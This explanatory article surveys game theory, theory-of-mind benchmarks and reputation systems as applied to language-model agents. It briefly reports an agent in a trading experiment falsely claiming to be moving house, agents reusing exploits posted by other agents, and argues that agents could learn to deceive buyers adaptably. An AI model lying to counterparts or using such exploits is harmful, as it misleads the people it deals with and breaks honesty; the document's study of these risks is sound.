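# Social cognition, reputation and coalition formation among artificial agents

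## What are social cognition, reputation and coalitions, and why might artificial agents show them?

Social cognition is the set of abilities an individual uses to keep track of others. The best known is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, believe and want, and to predict their behaviour from it. A reputation is what others believe about an agent's past conduct and use in deciding how to treat it. A coalition is a subset of agents who coordinate their actions for their joint benefit. Psychologists, biologists and economists developed these ideas to describe people and other animals. Researchers now apply them to AI systems because these systems have begun to trade, negotiate and share work with one another.

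### Artificial agents and where they meet

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text. It becomes a language-model agent when someone gives it a goal, a memory and the means to act or send messages over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the core of such an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as running a program or posting an offer, and feeds the results back in as text. Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that would count as planning if they came from a person, and they make no claim about whether it understands or intends anything. Words like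 "trust" and "punish" are best read the same way when applied to a model.

Markets are one place where agents meet. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed 69 of its employees about what they would like to buy and sell, then let a Claude agent bargain for each of them in an office marketplace for a week. Nobody could intervene once trading began. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Commercial versions are appearing. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency exchange's market in which agents hire and pay one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect such trade to grow into a vast, unplanned economy closely connected to the human one.

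Agents also meet in shared workspaces, where each acts for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, give as examples a common codebase, a team's chat channel and a group food order. They simulated four such environments, and in all four the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

In teams, by contrast, the agents have a common goal. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 agents reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while working through a shared database. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village as an outside observer. Its agents have a shared goal and a computer each, and they communicate by group chat, email and documents. Contact between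 agents can also do harm. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a request and getting back a result. They struggle when the other is a long-lived peer with its own goals and no clear rank above or below them. People have institutions for dealing with such peers, but agents, in Anthropic's words, enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

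### The donation game

A peer is harder to deal with than a tool because its interests may differ from one's own. Economists study this problem through social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. One of the simplest is the donation game. In the standard form, which *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses, a donor can cooperate by paying a cost c to give a receiver a benefit b (b > c > 0), or defect by refusing, in which case the donor pays nothing and the receiver gets nothing.

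Let b = 3 and c = 1, and let two agents, A and B, decide at the same moment whether to help each other. Each then plays donor and receiver at once, which makes the game a form of the well-known prisoner's dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, with 3 rather than 2 if B cooperates and 0 rather than −1 if B defects. The same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. So two agents who each choose well for themselves get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each.

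Repeated play can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose that after every round there is a probability w that the same two agents play again, and that B cooperates until A defects, then defects forever. If A always cooperates, its expected total is 2 + 2w + 2w² + ..., or 2/(1 − w). If A defects at once, it gets 3 and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, or when w is at least 1/3. Cooperating yields an expected 20 at w = 0.9, but only 2.5 at w = 0.2, where defecting is better. For a general benefit b and cost c, the threshold is c/b, so a lower probability of playing again is enough when c is small relative to b.

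B's rule is a severe form of direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you. Tit-for-tat is milder. A player using it cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move. It has the same threshold of c/b, and it won the tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised.

Reciprocity has limits that matter for interpreting experiments on AI agents. Repetition can sustain cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, because two agents who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long they play. In theory, cooperation fails entirely if the players know which round is last. In the last of ten rounds, a self-interested player defects because no later round depends on that choice. Since both players will defect in round ten whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning, called backward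 induction, applies to every earlier round. Direct reciprocity also requires the same partners to meet again. Among strangers, indirect reciprocity can take its place, with agents helping those who are known to have helped others.

### Why people have these capacities

The social brain hypothesis, which the Oxford psychologist Robin Dunbar has developed since the early 1990s, links social capacity to brain size. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) argue that animals solve an ecological problem by living in a cohesive, bonded group, and that holding such a group together takes a large brain. Individuals in larger groups leave more offspring, so the argument does not depend on selection between whole groups.

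The main evidence, reported by Dunbar (2024) in *The social brain hypothesis*, is that the typical group size of primate species correlates positively with the size of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain. The equation for apes predicts groups of about 150 for modern humans, and Dunbar finds this figure confirmed in 23 studies of personal networks and communities. Several studies suggest that theory of mind is one of the capacities through which a larger brain supports a larger group.

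Other biologists put more weight on food. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis of 144 species that tested both dietary and social factors and found an effect only of diet. The paper's own analysis found that lineages that moved to more complex social lives evolved relatively larger brains, while lineages that moved to eating leaves evolved relatively smaller ones. Dunbar replies that the critics mistake a constraint for a cause. In his view, group size selects for large brains, which then require a richer diet to fuel them. Four separate path analyses (a statistical method for comparing possible chains of causes) support this ordering. The case that social life played some part looks good, but how large a part is still in dispute.

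A group of 15 contains 105 pairs of individuals and a group of 150 contains 11,175, far more than anyone could watch. Dunbar proposed in 1993 that language evolved partly to help people keep track of one another in large groups. Talk maintains bonds more efficiently than the grooming other primates rely on, and it lets people learn how others behave faster than they could by direct observation. By Dunbar's figures, about 60 per cent of human conversation time is about relationships and personal experiences. Only part of this is gossip in the strict sense of passing on an evaluation of a third party, but that part lets everyone learn from one person's bad experience whom to be wary of.

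### Three explanations for social behaviour in agents

A language model never lived in a group or needed allies to get food. If it still returns favours or protects its reputation, there are at least three possible reasons. The reason matters to anyone who deploys the model, because a change in incentives would stop some of this behaviour but not the rest.

One possible explanation is strategy, meaning that the agent calculates that the behaviour will raise its own payoff. Cooperation should then depend on the payoffs of the donation game. It should appear when enough future interactions are expected, respond to what the partner does and stop when it no longer benefits the agent. Some experimenters instruct agents to be strategic. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tells each agent that it is self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that its only aim is its own expected payoff. Cooperation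 under those instructions is evidence that a model can work out how to raise its payoff when told to, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it hasn't been given a goal.

The agent may instead copy patterns in human text, an explanation that can be called inheritance. People often write about favours, grudges and loyalty, and a model that has learned to continue such writing may also behave in the ways it describes. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog explained its slow reply by saying that "life got busy with moving into my new place". The agent had no place to move into, and the claim brought it no obvious benefit. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. Inherited behaviour should depend on cues that resemble human situations, such as names, a friendly tone or a familiar story, and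 should weaken when an experimenter removes them. It should also reproduce human errors. However, a match with human results does not establish inheritance, because a model can reach the same outcomes as people without sharing the decision process that led people to them, as *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns.

Finally, the agent may repeat behaviour that its training rewarded. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that fit a written set of principles. A model rewarded for being fair and helpful to users may behave the same way in a game against another program, where doing so serves no purpose. If this is the cause, the behaviour should persist after it stops benefiting the agent, and it should differ between developers' models and between versions of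 the same model.

| What the experimenter changes | Strategy predicts | Inheritance predicts | Training predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation stops paying, as in a known last round | It stops | It falls about as far as it does among people | It continues |
| Names, stories and other human-like cues disappear | No change | It weakens | Little change |
| Another developer's model plays the same game | Little change, if both models can work out the payoffs | Little change, if both learned from similar text | Possibly a large change |

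Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran something close to the tests in the first and last rows. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, told them how many rounds each game would last, and replaced words like "cooperate" with neutral letters such as J and F. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size did. The models differed far less in their skill at coordinating and thinking several steps ahead, so the gap in cooperation is hard to attribute to some models failing to understand games.

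The models diverged further in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round one, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and fell to zero in round ten, which is close to what a strategic player would do. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round ten. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time at the end of such games, so neither model simply reproduced human behaviour. Claude cooperated after 92.8 per cent of its opponents' cooperative moves and after only 4.5 per cent of their defections, much like tit-for-tat. Some of its opponents were programs that always defect, so part of its decline from nearly 100 per cent in round one was probably retaliation, and it may be more willing to cooperate with a cooperative partner in the last round than the average suggests.

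Affonso interprets Claude's pattern as a value instilled by training. That is the most natural interpretation, but the study's design cannot rule out that the model never applied backward induction to the problem. The individual percentages are also rough, because the leading models played each combination of game and opponent only once.

Other studies also found differences between models. Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, found that under identical rules, cooperation rose over successive generations of agents with one company's model and fell with another's. In *Project Deal*, the choice of model had a statistically significant effect on prices, but instructions to bargain aggressively did not once the analysts controlled for the sellers' asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books, again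 found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. *SODE* (2026) links the differences to types of training. Models trained to follow instructions often complied so passively that others could exploit them, and models trained to reason at length tended to chase short-term gains until cooperation broke down. Presenting the game to the reasoning models as a long one restored their reciprocity.

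The three explanations are difficult to apply mainly because they can mix. Game theory textbooks are also human text, and they give defecting in the last round as the standard answer, so Gemini's drop to zero could be a calculation, a remembered lesson or both. A model's written reasoning does not settle the matter either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting in a task where they lost nothing by helping the others. Some models still withheld help, and wrote about leverage and bargaining as they did so. They had little to gain from bargaining in this task, and the language may well come from the many human negotiations in which holding back does bring an advantage.

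Much of this evidence also comes from models that are not full agents. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), game studies have typically used plain models working from a script in their prompt, without tools or added planning components. A choice between J and F in a ten-round game is a clean measurement, but an agent that keeps files, works for days and meets the same counterparts again has many more ways to act on what it has learned about them.

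## Can language models track what others know and act on it?

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with a false-belief task, a short story in which a character comes to believe something untrue. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the listener has to say where she will look for the marble.

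The right answer is the basket. To reach it, the listener must track both where the marble is and where Sally last saw it. The listener must also notice that Sally missed the move, and predict her action from what she believes rather than from the facts. The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a listener could have answered correctly by naming the marble's location, without considering Sally's beliefs. Children typically start to pass at about age four.

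A second-order task adds a belief about a belief. Suppose Sally looks back through a window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice her.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | In the box | Anne moved it |
| Where will Sally look? | In the box | Sally saw the move |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | In the basket | Anne doesn't know that Sally saw |

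Only the last question is second-order, because it concerns what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Agents that deal with one another have to keep track of similar things. A selling agent may need to know whether a buyer has heard about a rival offer, and whether the buyer realises that the seller has heard about it too.

### The early dispute

The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT models could pass false-belief tasks, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to model language. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories for the tests, so that the models could not rely on ones they had already seen. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In 2024 Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched people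 on false beliefs and was better at understanding irony.

Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a story could undo such results. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled them. *ToMBench* (2024) relates such failures to "Clever Hans", a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues. On this view, the models had learned the usual pattern of false-belief stories from human text and were not reasoning about anyone's mind.

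Sclar and colleagues went further by generating stories with a program and searching for the ones that models most often got wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy fell to 9 per cent for GPT-4o and to zero for Llama-3.1-70B. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, these figures don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary ones. Adults also sometimes fail altered versions.

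Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models. Only 34 per cent of them responded to what a story implied about a character's knowledge, and larger models responded more. None fully reproduced the stories' effect on people, which suggests that the statistics of language explain only part of human performance.

### Reasoning models and changed stories

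Ullman tested a model that answered immediately. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without its thinking mode. All of them got full marks on first-order Sally-Anne stories, and all but Grok-3-mini did so on second-order ones.

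The researchers then wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that the stories could not have been in any model's training data. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and later reads the label. With thinking switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of social reasoning. Their comparison can't firmly establish this, because Claude has still had all of its training when thinking is switched off.

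Nearly every model failed on two altered stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room, where the flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase. Claude chose the chest and called the story "a classic false belief task". The researchers suspect that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. But readers also learn from the story that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and plenty of people might choose the chest too, so this failure is weak evidence without human scores on the same story.

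Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work are better evidence of the same tendency. On a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories, OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36 per cent of the questions about characters whose beliefs were true. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, answering 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions and 80.5 per cent of the true-belief questions correctly. So o1-preview's perfect score is probably due partly to answering as if characters are mistaken.

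### Following a conversation

*FANToM* (2023) is a benchmark, or standard test, made of small talk among several people, which is harder to follow than a story about one marble. Someone leaves, the others share news, and the person returns. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers questions about what a participant believes, who could answer a question about the news, and who had access to it. The strictest score counts a scenario only if the model gets every question about it right, since all the questions depend on the same facts about who was present.

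People scored 87.5 per cent on this measure in 2023, and GPT-4 scored 12.3. In a 2026 re-run on a fifth of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Part of the improvement may come from the marking, which was done by fixed rules in the original and by a language model in the re-run, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

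The remaining errors are often elementary. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, said that a latecomer knew a story told before he arrived. The models did better when choosing between two statements about what a person believed than when listing everyone who knew something, although both tasks could be done from the same record of who heard what. The benchmark also has faults. In one scenario, a speaker greets Nina as Elena, who had heard his story earlier. The answer key marks a model wrong for inferring that he thinks Nina knows the story.

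*ABACUS* (2026) tested a newer model, Kimi K3, on a different selection from FANToM. It paired questions about the same participant and counted a conversation only if the model answered all six correctly, which Kimi K3 did in 35 per cent of cases. This score is lower than GPT-5.5's, but it doesn't show that Kimi K3 is worse, because the measure differs from FANToM's own. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that results for 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, also varied widely from one ability to another on CogToM, a collection of more than 8,000 items covering 46 types of test.

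### Does success show real understanding?

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind as a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour. Someone with such a model should reason the same way when only the superficial details of a situation change.

Their first task has a character standing beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he believes the box holds only a fruit he dislikes. The researchers tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its predictions matched a set of rules that imitates human judgment better than they matched simpler rules that left out beliefs, desires or the effort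 of walking.

The second task is set at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Each case matches one in the first task, with waiting in place of walking. If GPT-4o applied one causal model to both tasks, its predictions in the two should correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation was 0.48. When GPT-4o was instead asked to infer the character's beliefs or desires from his action, its answers about beliefs correlated fairly well across the tasks (0.78), but those about desires hardly did (0.18). GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each task. Given the beliefs and desires it had inferred from an action, it often would not have predicted that action.

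The two tasks are equivalent only if waiting 85 minutes deters people as a walk across a room does, and the researchers think that changing the deterrent probably weakened GPT-4o's performance. That would not explain the inconsistency within a single task, which is the more damaging result. The study tested only one version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, and no reasoning models. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o performed about as well as people on stories about beliefs, intentions and emotions, even in the hardest conditions. The two findings are compatible, because a model can give human-like answers to many stories without deriving them from one set of principles.

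Sahin and colleagues looked for the principles inside two smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. They studied attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded each head's output on one story, substituted it while the model processed a closely matched story, and measured how much the answer shifted. One group of heads detected whether a character's belief still matched the facts, and a later group retrieved the answer.

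In Qwen, largely the same heads did this when the prompt contained no minds, only an outdated photograph or computer code in which one variable keeps an old copy of a list after the original changes. A signal taken from the photograph prompts changed the answers about beliefs slightly more than a signal taken from the belief prompts. The models were therefore doing more than repeating familiar stories, but much of the mechanism was a general one for detecting outdated records. People seem to be different, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers dispute how to interpret this. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs.

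### From answering to acting

All these tests measure literal theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about other minds correctly. An agent also needs functional theory of mind, the ability to act well on those answers. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks miss this second ability because researchers borrowed them from human psychology. People who can predict what a partner will do normally use the prediction when choosing their own actions, but Riemer and colleagues found that language models often don't.

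They measure literal ability by how far an agent's predictions differ from the partner's actual moves. For functional ability they use regret, the reward an agent gave up by not responding in the best way to its partner. Over T rounds it is

regret = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + ... + (r_T* − r_T),

where r is what the agent earned in a round and r* is what the best response would have earned.

In their simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, playing paper scores 1 every round, while choosing evenly among the three moves averages 0, a regret of 1 per round.

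| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round, had it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table-based program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

LLAMA-2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as badly as chance. Even when the researchers told LLAMA-3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was 0.238, worse than that of the simple program, which had to learn both the partner's habit and the scoring rules for itself.

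Even play is the game's Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it, but Riemer and colleagues argue that it gives up an easy gain against the actual opponent. The more serious limitation is the age of the models. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller reasoning model trained on the outputs of a larger one, played better than the simple program even though its stated predictions were poor. This success was narrow, since the model's regret rose to 0.906 against a partner that copied the model's previous move.

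The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this separation the "knowing-doing gap". *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also appears in written questions, using 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has mould inside and walks to the till. The model must say whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. GPT-5 answered 98.5 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, but only 64.4 per cent of those about behaviour and 40 per cent of those about reasonableness. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the last score indicates a systematic error, in which the model judges Mary as if she knew about the mould.

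Among the 21 models, o1-preview was best at predicting behaviour (84.1 per cent) and DeepSeek-R1 at judging it (65.8 per cent). Some models did much better when reminded of their own answer about the character's knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgment. It evidently had the relevant fact and could use it, but often did not do so without the reminder. GPT-4o reached only 42.2 per cent on judgment even with the reminder. SimpleToM consists of questions about stories, so it tests whether models use a belief in further reasoning, not whether they act on it.

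### Coordinating with a partner

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) use a word game that does require models to act, though only by making a single choice. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef and the other a carpenter, and the words are "recipe", "saw", "table" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "table", which fits both jobs. If only the chef knows the other's profession, both should choose "saw", because the carpenter has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, both should ignore their professions and choose "time", a common word unrelated to either job.

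Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two conditions. When one player knew more than the other, most of the 14 models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, usually because the better-informed player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless it was prompted to reflect on its partner's knowledge. Gemini also generated the word lists, which may have favoured it, and most of the other models were small.

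The most demanding test, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), puts agents in a simulated house. It has 300 tasks, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send a limited number of messages. One agent might have to put a bowl on a table in a room that another cannot enter. If p is "the bowl is on the table", then K_B(p) means that B knows p. A task in which C must check that B knows requires K_C(K_B(p)), and tasks nest up to three levels of knowledge. A program first ran every task with all the secrets revealed and rejected those that agents still couldn't complete, so trouble moving around the house should not explain the failures.

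Seven models attempted each task three times and afterwards answered questions about what the other agents knew. The scores below are percentages, averaged over single attempts.

| Model | Hard tasks solved | Belief questions on hard tasks | Standard tasks solved | Belief questions on standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 6.7 | 63.3 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| o3 | 5.0 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 34.2 |
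| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 44.2 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 4.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.3 | 36.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.3 | 31.7 | 10.8 | 21.7 |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model solved any hard task in all three attempts. They examined 40 failures and traced 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent revealed the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. Other agents kept asking a partner to act in a room it couldn't enter.

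Part of the large gap between the first two columns comes from how the researchers made the hard tasks. They generated them mainly from examples that current models had failed to complete, which lowers the scores for action but not necessarily the scores for belief questions. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. The increments between the published percentages also suggest about 40 scored tasks in each set rather than the full 150, and missing runs counted as failures for Kimi K2.5 and the last two models. A wasted message doesn't always show that an agent misjudged its partner's knowledge, since the agent may have judged correctly and planned badly. The results support the claim that a model's ability to answer questions about what others know can differ from its ability to act on that knowledge, but they are a poor guide to the size of the difference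 in ordinary work or in the newer versions that several of these models now have.

### Does an agent need a model of minds?

Muchovej and colleagues think it matters whether a system has a causal model of minds, because with one, people could trust its social judgments in situations unlike its training data. Riemer and colleagues prefer to define the ability by what an agent achieves. An agent might predict a partner perfectly from a signal that only correlates with the partner's beliefs, or respond well without making an explicit prediction.

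Agents can often cooperate without modelling each other's minds. In a repeated donation game, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation by copying the partner's last move. Modelling each partner can even be wasted effort. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that tried to predict one another's next choice in a competitive task were right only about 30 per cent of the time, and seeing the other's past moves did not help. The paper proposes that each agent instead reason from the scene they all share, which takes no extra work as the team grows. Modelling minds is more useful when partners have different information, as in the word game and the simulated house, because the agent then has to work out what to tell whom.

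An agent could deceive people without representing what they believe, even though a lie works by giving someone a false belief. It could learn from experience that a certain false statement makes buyers pay more, and repeat it. This requires only a good prediction of how people respond to what it says. An agent relying on habit may get caught when circumstances change, for example if it tells its usual lie to a buyer who has already inspected the goods. An agent that tracks what the buyer has seen can choose a lie that the buyer cannot check. Poor scores on belief tests are therefore little reassurance that an agent won't deceive people in familiar settings. If an agent had some incentive to deceive, better scores would be a reason to expect its deception to be more adaptable.

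## How does reputation make strangers cooperate, and when does it fail?

An agent that cheats a buyer may never meet that buyer again, so the buyer may have no chance to retaliate but can still tell others. If enough of the agent's future partners hear about it and refuse to help, cheating hurts the agent even if no two agents ever meet twice. This is how indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation among strangers, and it depends on how much they know about one another.

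### How much must agents know?

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derives the basic condition from a donation game with two types of agent: defectors, who never help, and discriminators, who help unless they know the other agent is a defector. An agent knows its partner's reputation with probability q, and in each meeting both agents are donor and recipient at once.

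| | Meeting a discriminator | Meeting a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a discriminator** | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| **Payoff to a defector** | b(1 − q) | 0 |

The factor 1 − q appears because a discriminator helps a defector only when it doesn't recognise it. Now suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator and a few defectors arrive. Almost every meeting is then with a discriminator, so only the first column matters. Discriminators do better if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to

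q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. At q = 0.5, a discriminator earns 2 per meeting and a defector 1.5, so defectors cannot spread. At q = 0.2, the discriminator still earns 2 but the defector earns 2.4, because four out of five partners don't know its reputation and help it. The condition has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, except that the chance of knowing a partner's reputation replaces the chance of meeting the partner again.

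Discriminators can resist invasion by defectors more easily than they can establish themselves among defectors. In a population of defectors, a lone discriminator loses c(1 − q) per meeting and gains nothing. Nowak's payoffs imply that discriminators outperform defectors only when their share of the population exceeds c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)). That share falls from one half at q = 0.5 to under 6 per cent at q = 0.9, so good information also makes cooperation much easier to establish.

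The table also assumes that a defector already has a bad reputation when it arrives. In the earlier model from *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), agents give unknown partners the benefit of the doubt, so a defector prospers until someone sees it refuse help. Cooperation then requires both q > c/b and an average lifetime of more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds, which is five rounds for b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5.

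### Image scoring and its flaw

Nowak and Sigmund gave each agent an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the agent helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each agent has a strategy, a number k, and helps any recipient whose score is at least k. In one simulation, 100 agents began with random strategies and each had an average of 2.5 interactions per generation, too few for direct reciprocity to work. More successful agents left more offspring. After 166 generations every agent had k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers.

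When only about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperation fell sharply as groups grew. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population on average in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Each agent had the same number of interactions at every group size, so the likely cause is that a smaller fraction of a large group learns about any one act.

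Image scoring has a flaw, which Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses a point, exactly as if it had refused a generous agent. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, provide a rule that shows how serious this is. It applies when everyone can see everyone's reputation, which is either good or bad. An agent should help if

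(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × value of a good reputation > c.

Under image scoring, an agent earns a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing, whoever the recipient is. If reputation depends on an agent's latest act as a donor, and partners help only those with good reputations, then a good reputation is worth one extra act of help received, or b. When b = 3 and helping lowers the donor's payoff by c = 1, an agent that cares about its own payoff should help everybody, including known defectors. Nobody then has a reason to punish defectors by refusing them help, so the threat that deterred defection disappears.

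Under image scoring, an agent that fails to help by accident loses a point, so its next partner may refuse to help it. That partner then loses a point for refusing, and a third agent may refuse to help the partner. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later studies in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once agents made errors.

### Standing and the leading eight

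The economist Robert Sugden described a better rule in 1986. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing, so refusing to help a defector doesn't hurt a donor's standing. An observer who follows this rule has to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
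|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Under simple standing, an agent facing a defector will be judged good whether or not it helps, so it may as well avoid the cost of helping. Stern judging gives it another reason to refuse, because helping would give it a bad reputation. Both norms satisfy the rule above even if assessments are often wrong. An error rate of μ reduces the difference in brackets to 1 − 2μ, so at b = 3 and c = 1 agents still have reason to help good recipients as long as fewer than a third of assessments are wrong.

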